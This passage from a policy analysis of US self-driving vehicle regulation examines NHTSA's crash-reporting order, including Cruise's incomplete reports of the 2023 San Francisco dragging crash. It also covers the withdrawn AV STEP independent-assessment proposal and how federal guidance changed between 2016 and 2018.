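| One operator per car | Yes | Companies that used two; Uber's own earlier practice |
| No safety plan or operational safety manager | Yes, if the form asked | Safety management systems, as used in aviation |
| Phone use and rarely checked videos | Not from the written policy; only from inspection records | Uber's own rules |
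| Factory emergency braking off, and no hard braking to soften a crash | Only if Uber had to disclose it | The unmodified Volvo |
| Tracking history discarded; no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks | Unlikely from a summary | No agreed measure of perception |

NHTSA's position in the last row is well supported. UL 4600, a standard for building a safety case for automated vehicles, was still awaiting approval in late 2019, and it was intended for finished vehicles, not test programs. Uber's own engineers saw the same gap. *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), presented at a June 2019 workshop, listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" among the industry's unsolved problems. A reviewer might still have asked what the car would do if someone crossed in the middle of a block, since Uber trained its operators for that situation and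 they met it routinely. But a reviewer would have needed detailed technical questions or a test to discover the discarded tracking history, and a 70-page summary is not much help with either.

The objection is much weaker for the first three rows. Officials can ask how many people are in the car, or how often a supervisor checks the video, without an agreed measure of machine perception. SAE had published guidelines in 2015 that covered the training and oversight of test operators. Pennsylvania began reviewing test programs in July 2018, and for testing above 25 mph it asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before they got a permit. Officials could therefore find things to question in such plans, though this doesn't show that their questions prevented crashes. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive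 study had measured how well state rules work.

Pennsylvania's guidance also had the benefit of hindsight, since state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A reviewer in 2017 would have heard Uber's argument that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and might well have accepted it.

A single review at the start of testing would have missed Uber's later decision to remove the second operator from its cars, which is why the word "ongoing" in H-19-48 is important. Uber was already testing in autonomous mode by September 2016, with two operators in each car, and went down to one a year later. A reviewer who had to be told about changes could have asked what would replace the second operator, and then asked for the video-inspection records. Uber couldn't have produced a full set, because it kept records only of the checks that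 found an infraction.

A review of that kind, with access to records and repeated as the program changed, would have had a reasonable chance of exposing the poor supervision of operators and a much smaller chance of finding the software fault. It would also have taken far more than four hours a year. Requiring the document without the review would have achieved much less, because Uber would have had to describe its phone ban but nobody would have had to check whether operators obeyed it. Approval after a quick reading could even do harm, since companies value official approval. Pennsylvania officials, for example, believed developers wanted the state's voluntary permits because they served as its stamp of approval.

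## Mandatory crash reporting and the Cruise case

The Tempe crash made national news because a woman died, but most crashes attract far less attention. Until 2021, NHTSA learned of them only if the press, the police or the company mentioned them. On June 29 of that year, the agency issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which required companies to report certain crashes themselves. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

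### What the order requires

The Safety Act lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Because this is a power to collect information, NHTSA could require crash reports without deciding how well a car should drive or devising the objective tests that make a driving standard so hard to write.

The order binds the manufacturers, software developers, suppliers and fleet operators it names. The original list included Waymo, Cruise, General Motors (GM) and Apple. It also included Tesla, which is absent from the VSSA Index. Unlike the self-assessment, the order covers Level 2 driver assistance. It also applies to prototypes, with or without a safety operator, so it would have covered Uber's test car in Tempe.

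A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company would not have to report a crash if the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking allegedly caused two other vehicles to collide. The reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, and a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice even if the company hasn't verified it.

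NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), differs from the original in several ways.

| | Original order, June 2021 | Third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Follow-up | Update on the tenth day, then monthly if there is new information | Monthly, if there is new information in certain fields |
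| What makes an ADS crash serious | Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, but a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
| What makes a Level 2 crash serious | The same list as for ADS | The new ADS list without tow-aways |
| Less serious ADS crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
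| Month with no crashes | A report saying so | No report |
| Maximum civil penalty | $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million for a related series | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, the company's written account of the crash.

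### Crash counts without a denominator

Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems between June 2025, when the third amendment took effect, and the end of that year. NHTSA says that by July 2026, following up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency doesn't say how many of these 14 actions concerned driverless cars. The actions are still the clearest evidence that NHTSA uses the reports, since each recall obliged a company to fix something.

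The crash counts don't show whether ADS or Level 2 systems are safer. Companies have to report even fairly minor ADS crashes but only serious Level 2 ones, and Level 2 systems are in a vast number of privately owned cars, while ADS fleets are small. The reports also include crashes in which another driver was entirely to blame. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also learn of, and therefore report, more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

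Above all, the order doesn't ask how far the vehicles drove, so nobody can work out a crash rate from its data alone.

### What Cruise told regulators

In 2023 Cruise, a GM subsidiary, was carrying passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars. At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

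Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a misclassification. According to Cruise, the software tracked both the pedestrian and the other car correctly before the first impact, but then misclassified the Cruise car's collision with her as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed by keeping the software from recognizing that the car was already in the outermost lane.

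Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, interviewed 88 people and found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video without explaining it.

The plan failed with NHTSA during a videoconference that morning. The part of the video that showed the dragging didn't play, and the Cruise employees didn't mention it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise describes what followed. Cruise sent the agency the video later that day, then filed its one-day report. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the dragging out of the narrative and out of its ten-day report of October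 11. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash.

Two California agencies also regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. According to the DMV's suspension order (attached to a filing by the CPUC, 2023), the video Cruise showed on October 3 ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video in its briefings. Both accounts could be true if the connection failed, which the firm thought had probably happened in three of the briefings.

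The CPUC heard about the crash by telephone. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) alleges that Cruise's representative said only that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The commission requested the video on October 5 and received the full version on October 19. On October 24, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies. The CPUC called that claim misleading.

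Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the initial collision. It found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because the finding dealt mainly with the briefings and the charge concerned the written report. But the later admission carries more weight, since Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise.

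### Which penalties depended on a duty to report

| Outcome | Date | Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension | October 24, 2023 | Loss of permits for driverless testing and deployment | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| Recall | November 2023 | Software update for all 950 cars | NHTSA's recall system |
| CPUC settlement | June 20, 2024 | $112,500 | State duty to share collision reports; rule against misleading the commission |
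| NHTSA consent order | September 26, 2024 | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting | The Standing General Order |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 | $500,000 and three years of obligations | Law against false records in federal investigations |

The California DMV's suspension did Cruise the most harm, and it didn't depend on a duty to report crashes. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds, the first being that the cars were unsafe. The DMV could act at once because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas NHTSA had no such permit to withdraw.

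Cruise paid about $2.1 million in the three financial resolutions, all for incomplete or false accounts of the crash, not for the dragging itself. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC's share was the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days. CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024) records the decision accepting the settlement.

NHTSA's penalty depended entirely on the crash-reporting order. The consent order doesn't explain how the parties arrived at $1.5 million, but a rough calculation suggests it was close to the maximum for the two October reports. The first remained uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. If each day counts as a violation, the maximum for the 54 violations would be $1.24 million at the 2021 rate and $1.51 million at the 2025 rate. The nine-figure ceiling therefore matters little for a single crash. The settlement also released Cruise from civil penalties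 over all its earlier reports under the reporting order, including four others it had amended to add missing details.

The criminal case is less clear-cut. Prosecutors didn't need the Standing General Order in principle, because the law on false records can apply to a document that a company volunteers. But the order produced the evidence by requiring Cruise to describe the post-crash events in writing, which put the omission on record. Without the order, there might have been only a meeting with a faulty video link, followed by an email with the complete video attached.

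GM had published a self-assessment by September 2018, five years before the crash. It played no visible part in what followed, and the consent order, the CPUC ruling and the prosecutors' announcement do not mention it. NHTSA's guidance on self-assessments suggests moving off the road after a crash, which is what the Cruise car was trying to do. A company could have truthfully written that its cars pull over after a collision, and readers would have taken this for a safety feature.

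The consent order required far more of Cruise than any self-assessment did. Every 90 days, Cruise had to give NHTSA its mileage by zip code, its known traffic violations, and the safety measures and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. The reports went to the agency, not the public. They also had little time to be useful, because GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

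### Redacted narratives, late reports and missing mileage

Mandatory reports can still be false, as Cruise's were. NHTSA could have noticed, because it had the full video from the first day, but the false account went uncorrected for a month. The California agencies learned of Cruise's omission partly by talking to other agencies. Reporting to several regulators made the omission harder to keep hidden, although none of them had a routine for comparing what Cruise had told each of them.

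Outsiders see less than NHTSA does because a company can keep the narrative out of the public version of a report. The company ticks a box, brackets the words it considers confidential and sends NHTSA a justification, and the public version shows a redaction notice in their place. NHTSA can reject the claim and tells companies to keep requests narrow, but PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) describes the agency as publishing redacted reports first and reviewing the claims for possible later release. In 2025 Tesla's public reports on its Austin robotaxis had their narratives redacted, while Waymo's generally did not. The narrative matters most in a case like Cruise's, because the other fields would have shown that a car had hit a pedestrian but not that it had dragged her.

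Some reports also arrive too late to help investigators who need the vehicle's data in the first week. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after receiving reports on crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delay and had since been fixed.

NHTSA chose not to require companies to report mileage under its crash reporting order. The Safety Act's wording, "answers to specific questions", looks broad enough to cover mileage, and the agency required it from Cruise in the consent order. The 2025 amendment did not add the mileage reporting that IIHS wants.

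### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA narrowed the order on April 24, 2025, as part of a wider framework for automated vehicles. It did so mainly because some types of crash had seldom led to any follow-up, or had happened in circumstances where the automation probably played no meaningful part. Several companies were also filing reports on the same crash, and companies with nothing to report were filing every month to say so. The agency maintains that most crashes reportable under the old versions still are. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*.

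NHTSA now expects crash-reporting paperwork to take about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, 39% less than before, at a cost of about $2.4 million. That averages 175 hours per company, compared with the 600 hours NHTSA estimates for one self-assessment. Each crash report takes about two hours.

It is hard to object to ending duplicate reports or dropping reports of minor collisions in which another car bumped a driverless one. The case for dropping reports of Level 2 tow-aways is weaker. A crash that leaves a car undrivable is not trivial, even if no air bag opened and nobody went to the hospital, and a cluster of such crashes could point to a defect before anyone is hurt. NHTSA may be right that these reports were rarely useful, but its 2026 notice gives no figures that outsiders could use to check this.

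Dropping the monthly "nothing to report" filing also has a drawback, because it makes concealed crashes harder to detect. Under the original order, a company that concealed a crash had to make a false statement every month. Now it only has to stay silent, which is still a violation but leaves no false document for prosecutors to use. The current rules also require fewer reports soon after a crash. Cruise filed two incomplete reports in October 2023 because the version then in force required an update on the tenth day. Under the current rules, it would have owed one report within five days and no update until mid-November.

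The changes also mean that crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. A fall in reported crashes could reflect the new thresholds as easily as safer cars, so analysts have to limit comparisons to crashes that both versions of the order cover.

### Turning the order into a regulation

NHTSA can rewrite the order without first publishing a proposal for comment, and the current version will expire in April 2028 unless the agency renews it. A regulation would not expire, and the agency would normally have to publish a proposal and respond to objections before changing it.

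Because lawyers move between NHTSA and the companies it regulates, it is more valuable for outsiders to see a proposed change, and the data behind it, before it takes effect. Simshauser, who signed the 2025 amendment for NHTSA, appears on the 2021 service list as general counsel of Motional, one of the companies that had to report. Jeff Eyres, NHTSA's contact for questions about the original order, appears on the 2025 list at Ford. Few lawyers know this field, so such moves are unsurprising, and they don't show that the amendment was wrong.

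The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda included a rule to write the reporting requirements into NHTSA's regulations, but the agency was still developing the proposal at the end of July 2026. It has sought approval to keep collecting reports under the order, and has said it wants one consistent federal system instead of requirements that differ by state.

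## AV STEP, a voluntary program with independent assessment

NHTSA has twice turned to voluntary programs that go beyond the self-assessment to learn more about driverless vehicles before something goes wrong, rather than from crash reports afterward. The 2020 AV TEST Initiative collected basic facts about road tests. AV STEP, proposed in 2025, would have had an outside assessor review each company's safety evidence, but NHTSA withdrew the proposal before any company could join.

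### The AV TEST Initiative

The Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative invited companies and state governments to share information about testing, such as where it took place and the types of vehicle used. NHTSA displayed this information in an online tool. Nine companies, including Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Toyota, and eight states joined at the launch in June 2020.

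AV TEST was still among NHTSA's transparency programs in January 2025, but the agency's account suggests it had achieved little. In *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), NHTSA complained of "sparse public information about basic facts", such as how many ADS vehicles were on public roads and where. A working map of tests should have shown at least where they were. NHTSA added that the information the public did get was often "filtered through the companies that are proponents of their own technologies".

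### Who could join AV STEP

NHTSA published the AV STEP proposal on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Vehicle manufacturers, ADS developers, fleet operators and system integrators (companies that fit an ADS into a vehicle) would be able to apply, alone or together. They would have to keep operational control of the vehicles, which would exclude privately owned Level 3 cars. They could enter vehicles that were already legal to drive or that needed an exemption from the FMVSS.

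The program had two levels. Step 1 was for vehicles that, like Uber's test car in Tempe, had a trained person supervising the system and ready to take over. Step 2 was for vehicles that drove without a supervisor. A company with a mature system could start at Step 2. At either level, a vehicle could not carry members of the public while it relied on a supervisor.

### The independent assessment

Each applicant would have hired an outside assessor to decide which industry standards were relevant and whether the vehicles met each one fully, partly or not at all. The assessor would also have judged whether the evidence supported the company's safety case, and reviewed the company's staff training, dealings with local communities and ability to record the required data.

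The safety case review was the most demanding part. It covered nine topics, including whether the company had considered the full range of situations that could lead to a crash and whether its simulation tools were accurate. The assessor would also look at how the company managed safety, including whether leaders discouraged staff from raising concerns and whether the people supervising vehicles worked shifts that were too long. An assessor with those instructions would almost certainly have noticed that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan in 2018.

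NHTSA believed no existing test could establish that an ADS was safe, so it proposed to judge the engineering process and the company's resources instead. It warned that admission would "not be an assurance of safety".

Because applicants would choose and pay their assessors, the proposal included several safeguards. NHTSA would reject an assessor that had a financial stake in the applicant or whose fee depended on the result. An applicant would have to disclose any other assessment it had started on the same subjects, so it couldn't hide an unfavorable one. It would also have to explain how it had responded to each recommendation. The assessor would list anything the applicant had refused to show it, and NHTSA could question the assessor directly.

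These rules would have reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. Cruise's own law firm had judged the company more leniently than prosecutors later did. An assessor that hopes to be hired again has a similar reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

### Reports to NHTSA and to the public

Participants would have reported every quarter and after certain events. NHTSA planned to publish much less than it received.

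| Subject | What NHTSA would receive | What NHTSA planned to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Number and identity of vehicles, by location | Number of vehicles and their zip codes |
| Miles driven by the ADS | Quarterly totals by zip code and hour of day | Undecided; NHTSA asked for comments |
| Independent assessment | A summary with findings, concerns and recommendations | A list of the standards the vehicle fully met |
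| Crashes | Reports even if the ADS was off, with any video of serious crashes | Nothing beyond the reports it already publishes under the Standing General Order |
| Traffic violations | All citations and any other violations the company knew of | Nothing specific |
| Stranded vehicles | Place, duration and cause of each recovery | Number and location of recoveries |

Mileage data would have let NHTSA calculate crash rates for participating fleets, which it can't do with data from the Standing General Order. Outsiders could have calculated them only if NHTSA chose to publish the mileage. The public list of standards would also have been flattering, because a vehicle that fully met three relevant standards and failed ten would have been listed with only the three it met.

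The reporting rules addressed two weaknesses that the Tempe crash had exposed. At Step 1, companies would have had to report figures on how well their supervisors performed, such as data from distraction monitoring. Koopman had asked Uber for similar figures in 2018. Companies would also have had to report significant operational changes. Seven days' notice would have been enough if the assessor thought a change would not materially affect its earlier findings. Otherwise, the company would have needed NHTSA's written approval. A switch from two operators per car to one would probably have counted as significant, though NHTSA planned to set the thresholds separately for each company.

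NHTSA could have tightened a participant's conditions or suspended the participant, immediately if the problem was severe. Suspension would have been a serious threat to a company with exempted vehicles, because the exemption would have lasted only while the company took part. A company whose cars met the FMVSS could have left the program and kept operating them, subject to NHTSA's usual recall powers.

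### The exemption on offer

The main benefit of joining was a new way to get an exemption. The options that existed in January 2025 suited small experiments better than a commercial fleet. NHTSA had received fewer than five requests for a general exemption for ADS vehicles and had granted one. The Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which covered research and demonstrations, had let 293 imported vehicles operate between 2016 and the end of 2023, often one vehicle at a time on a route that NHTSA had checked turn by turn.

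| Route | Terms in January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| General exemption | Up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which the company may sell | NHTSA announced a faster process in June 2025 |
| Automated Vehicle Exemption Program | Imported vehicles only, usually in small numbers and without fares | NHTSA expanded the program in April 2025 |
| AV STEP (proposed) | Imported or American-built vehicles, with no fixed limit on numbers; paid service if it furthered a public interest | NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 |

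Companies that needed no exemption would have had less certain benefits from joining. NHTSA suggested that participation could build public trust, and that state officials, insurers and business partners might prefer companies that had been through its review. Once enough companies had joined, competition might lead the rest to join too.

NHTSA estimated that 60 companies would be eligible and that five would apply each year. Allowing for departures, it expected 29 participants in the seventh year. That is 48% of the eligible companies, about the same as the 46% of developers with an entry on the VSSA Index in 2024. NHTSA also assumed that half the applicants would have paid for an independent assessment anyway, so many participants would have been the companies already most willing to let an outsider check their work.

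### Objections from industry and safety groups

Carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), called AV STEP "a positive step forward" in December 2024. But in its formal comments three months later, the Alliance (2025) predicted that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefit of taking part for most potential applicants.

Some of the Alliance's reasons were practical. A company would have to pay for a safety case and an assessment before it knew what conditions NHTSA would set or how many vehicles it could run. NHTSA had not committed to a deadline for reviewing applications. Companies would have to log every zip code entered by a system designed for highways across the country, and the requirement to report known traffic violations might mean reporting every moment a vehicle exceeded the speed limit. The Alliance also argued that the ban on carrying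 passengers with a supervisor on board could encourage companies to remove the supervisor too soon.

Another industry group, the ACES Mobility Coalition, was harsher. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's client alert, quotes its complaint that AV STEP added reporting burdens and restrictions "without providing any meaningful regulatory or safety benefits". The complaint about regulatory benefits was nearly right for a company whose cars were already legal.

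The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted NHTSA to make AV STEP mandatory, arguing that unproven technology doesn't belong on roads with unpredictable conditions. In *Looking Under the Hood* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee, the council also called for a binding ADS standard and for a person ready to take over in every passenger vehicle.

Making AV STEP mandatory would have solved the participation problem, but NHTSA couldn't have done that simply by rewriting the proposal. The agency can require companies to submit reports, but it has no general power to make them seek approval before using a car that meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

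### Disputes over assessors and state powers

The Alliance doubted that outside firms were capable of assessing a safety case and wanted carmakers to certify their own, as they do for the FMVSS. That would have removed AV STEP's main difference from the unreviewed self-assessment. The Alliance argued that if NHTSA kept the assessors, they would do most of the technical review, so the agency's own part should be fairly simple. It proposed that NHTSA treat an application as approved if it had not made a decision within 180 days.

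The National Safety Council feared such an outcome and urged NHTSA not to cede its authority to assessors. Under the proposal, a favorable assessment did not guarantee admission, but an agency with few specialists and a 180-day limit could easily have come to rely on whatever the assessor wrote.

In 2021, when NHTSA sought views on a possible ADS framework, Waymo, consumer advocates and New York City had all encouraged the agency to collect and review safety cases. By 2025 the disagreement was largely about who should review them, what the review would cost and what companies would get in return.

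The auto industry and city transport officials also disagreed about state and local powers. NHTSA proposed to leave state powers unchanged and to require participants to obey all state and local laws. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted federal law to override state law, known as preemption, on the design, construction and performance of participants' vehicles. States would have kept control of traffic law, registration and licensing. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, supported the reporting rules in *Cities Deserve a Say in AV STEP Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* but asked for a local role in reviewing exemptions.

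### The withdrawal

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. In the official summary, it explained that it had reevaluated the proposal, considered the comments and made progress on other ADS initiatives. According to a fuller account by Crowell & Moring, which misdates the proposal to 2026, NHTSA had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume of ADS operations" but concluded from the comments that it would get only "sparse participation". It also cited the disagreements over assessors and state powers.

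The prediction was plausible but untested. It relied on comments, some from trade groups that had a reason to exaggerate the burden while they bargained for lighter terms. But NHTSA itself had written in the original proposal that companies with compliant vehicles might have "less obvious interest" in joining. The number of companies is also an imperfect measure of the amount of driving, since a few large fleets could account for most of the miles.

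According to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, NHTSA decided that newer initiatives, including the expanded exemption program and the wider 2025 framework, served its aims better than AV STEP. These initiatives replaced AV STEP's benefits for companies more fully than its oversight. NHTSA still examines companies that request exemptions and can attach conditions, but AV STEP was its only plan for independently assessing fleets that need no exemption. NHTSA began work on performance standards for ADS in 2026, and these may eventually cover those fleets.

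### How easier exemptions weakened the incentive

A special exemption route benefits a company only to the extent that it improves on the company's next-best option. Suppose an exemption is worth *V* to a company, and its chance of getting one is *p* through AV STEP and *q* elsewhere. The benefit of using AV STEP is then (*p* − *q*)*V*. If, hypothetically, *V* is $100 million, *p* is 60% and *q* is 10%, the benefit is $50 million, which would justify extensive paperwork. If *q* rises to 50%, the benefit falls to $10 million, even though AV STEP has not changed. A company whose cars already meet the FMVSS does not need an exemption, so its *V* is zero.

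NHTSA raised *q* while AV STEP was pending. It expanded the research and demonstration program in April 2025. The law firm Sidley Austin notes that the agency began granting American companies exemptions under this program before it had finished the rule extending them to domestic manufacturers. Zoox received its general exemption in 2026, when there was no AV STEP to join. A general exemption still has to meet one of four legal tests, listed in a 2026 Federal Register notice. One is that the standard would prevent a company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a nonexempt one. By 2026, AV STEP's clearest remaining advantage was that it had no fixed limit on the number of vehicles.

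The industry was reluctant to join AV STEP even before NHTSA made exemptions easier to get. The Alliance filed its objections on March 17, 2025, more than a month before NHTSA announced its new framework. The easier exemptions then removed much of the remaining reason to join a program that many companies disliked.

The features that made the program informative also made it burdensome to join. A company would have had to pay for the assessment, collect new data and give a regulator a written list of its weaknesses. In return, its participation would have been better evidence of safety than a self-assessment is. But state officials and insurers can treat a company's absence as a warning only if most of its competitors take part. With five applicants a year, staying out would have looked normal for a long time, so companies would have felt little pressure to join.

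### Whether a better offer would have worked

AV STEP's failure may have had more to do with its incentives than with companies' willingness to accept outside assessment. If so, NHTSA gave up after a first draft. The Alliance had listed changes that would attract its members, and several would have barely reduced the program's rigor. NHTSA could have published standard conditions in advance, set itself a deadline and let highway systems report by road instead of by zip code. Other requests would have severely weakened the program, such as letting companies certify their own safety cases or waiving the Step 2 performance measures for companies that needed no exemption.

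Preemption might have attracted companies with ordinary cars, since they wanted it and didn't already have it. But NHTSA probably couldn't have granted it. The Safety Act displaces a state's vehicle standard when a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance, and no federal standard covers driving. Preemption could also have left the public worse off, because a state that lost powers like the one California used against Cruise would have been relying on a program that companies could leave at any time.

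NHTSA could also have reserved the fastest exemptions for companies that accepted an independent assessment, which would have kept *q* low and made the assessment worth its cost. Instead, it made exemptions easier to get without one. The case for a better-designed incentive is therefore fairly strong for robotaxis built without steering wheels or pedals. It is much weaker for ordinary cars with driving software, because companies could already put those on the road and NHTSA had little to offer them.

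## Federal vehicle guidance under successive administrations

The guidance behind the self-assessment has been more stable than AV STEP, the driverless-car proposal that NHTSA issued under President Biden and withdrew under President Trump. NHTSA published the first version of the guidance in 2016 and replaced it in 2017. The 2017 version has stayed in force, unrevised, through two changes of president, while a series of related documents have been issued.

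| Date | Document | President | Main new request to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* | Obama | Send NHTSA a letter on 15 topics before road testing |
| September 2017 | *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* | Trump | Publish a self-assessment on 12 elements |
| October 2018 | *Automated Vehicles 3.0* | Trump | Consider ways to keep test drivers attentive |
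| January 2020 | *Automated Vehicles 4.0* | Trump | None |
| January 2021 | *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* | Trump | None |
| April 2025 | AV Framework | Trump | None, and fewer crash reports |
| July 2026 | Notice of updated guidance | Trump | Comment on draft chapters as they appear |

### The 2016 letter

The Department of Transportation issued NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* on September 20, 2016, four months before President Obama left office. Its guidance for developers covered 15 topics, and NHTSA wanted each company to send it a letter explaining how its system compared with the guidance. The policy also included a model for state rules, a review of NHTSA's existing powers and a discussion of powers that Congress might add. One was the power to approve driverless vehicles before sale, which would have ended self-certification for them. Another was the power to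 order immediate action when a vehicle posed an imminent hazard.

The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA left open the possibility of requiring it. Summaries from the time differ on how firmly the agency had committed to doing so. Brown (2016), in a National Journal briefing, reported that companies would eventually have to submit the letter at least four months before road testing. *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy*, an alert from the law firm Dykema, said only that NHTSA "may" make it mandatory. Dykema's account is safer to rely on, because a requirement would have needed a separate rule and NHTSA had not proposed one.

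According to Dykema, companies already testing would have four months to send their letters once the Office of Management and Budget finished reviewing the paperwork. NHTSA's request for that review is dated December 20, 2016, so none of those letters could fall due before President Trump took office a month later. By September 2017 NHTSA had replaced the policy. The record therefore can't show whether companies would have been more candid in letters to a regulator than they later were in self-assessments.

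### What NHTSA softened in 2017

NHTSA called the new guidance "clearer, more streamlined, less burdensome". It differs from the previous guidance on several points that affect how much an outsider could learn from a company's answers.

| Point | 2016 policy | 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A letter to NHTSA | A public document, with a copy to NHTSA optional |
| Possible answers on each topic | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | Considered, or not applicable |
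| Timing | At least four months before road testing | "No waiting period or delay" |
| Later status | NHTSA might make it mandatory | "No compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism" |
| Level 2 driver assistance | Covered by 11 of the 15 topics | Not covered |
| Revision | Every year | "Regularly" |

The 2017 guidance changed the answers a company could give. In 2016 NHTSA asked for a letter, signed by a company official, stating whether the system met each part of the guidance, and one of the boxes was "does not meet". *DOT Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, described the letter as demonstrating compliance with a checklist. Under the 2017 guidance, a company can say that it considered crashworthiness without saying how well it did, so one that did badly can truthfully give the same answer as one that did well.

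Having companies publish their assessments instead of sending them to NHTSA probably also weakened the incentive to be accurate. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information on a material point can be a crime, as the Cruise case showed after the San Francisco crash. A company would have run some of that risk by signing a "meets" it knew to be wrong, but it runs much less by posting a general description on its own website. The 2017 change did benefit the public, because passengers and state officials can find a document on the web more easily than a letter to NHTSA's lawyers.

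Four months' notice would have given NHTSA time to ask questions before a car reached public roads. It would not have amounted to federal approval, and the agency had not promised to use the time. In 2017 NHTSA dropped the notice period and told companies they could start testing without waiting.

### The dropped topics

NHTSA cut three of the 15 topics: privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It narrowed a fourth, on recording and sharing data, to the data investigators need to reconstruct a crash.

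NHTSA gave a reason for each cut, and some are better than others. It argued that privacy is not directly relevant to vehicle safety and belongs mainly to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises to consumers. Some states already required registration for testing, so a federal request would have duplicated their work. The agency saw no consensus on ethical questions, such as how a car should choose between two harmful outcomes, and no way to measure an answer. It planned to develop test scenarios ending in an ethical decision. Little in the Tempe or San Francisco crashes suggests that a paragraph on ethics would have helped, since both cars' systems misidentified what was in front of them.

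The loss of data sharing was more serious. NHTSA said that companies were worried about their intellectual property and that there were no agreed safety metrics, and it encouraged the industry to work on both problems voluntarily. Crash data alone can't show how often a system fails without hitting anything, or how far it drives between failures. More than seven years later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was still asking for some of this information.

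NHTSA removed Level 2 systems from its guidance because commenters objected that some of the topics did not fit them. The 2016 policy had already dealt with most of this problem. Dykema's list marks four topics as inapplicable to Level 2, including the operational design domain and the fallback when a system fails. The other 11, such as cybersecurity and consumer education, apply equally to driver assistance. By dropping Level 2, NHTSA left carmakers with no federal invitation to explain publicly how they kept drivers attentive, and it had little regular information about these systems until the 2021 crash-reporting order.

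### Versions 3.0 and 4.0

Versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the guidance left the 12 elements and the self-assessment unchanged, although their numbering suggests that each document replaced the last.

*Automated Vehicles 3.0* came out on October 4, 2018, less than seven months after Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. It extended the policy from vehicle design to the wider road network and brought in the agencies responsible for highways, trucking companies and public transit. It also came closer than any of the other documents to a federal response to the crash. According to NHTSA, it offered states guidance on training and licensing test drivers, and suggested that companies consider ways to keep those drivers engaged. Uber's written policies already went at least that far before the crash. A year later, the NTSB called for assessments to be mandatory and evaluated.

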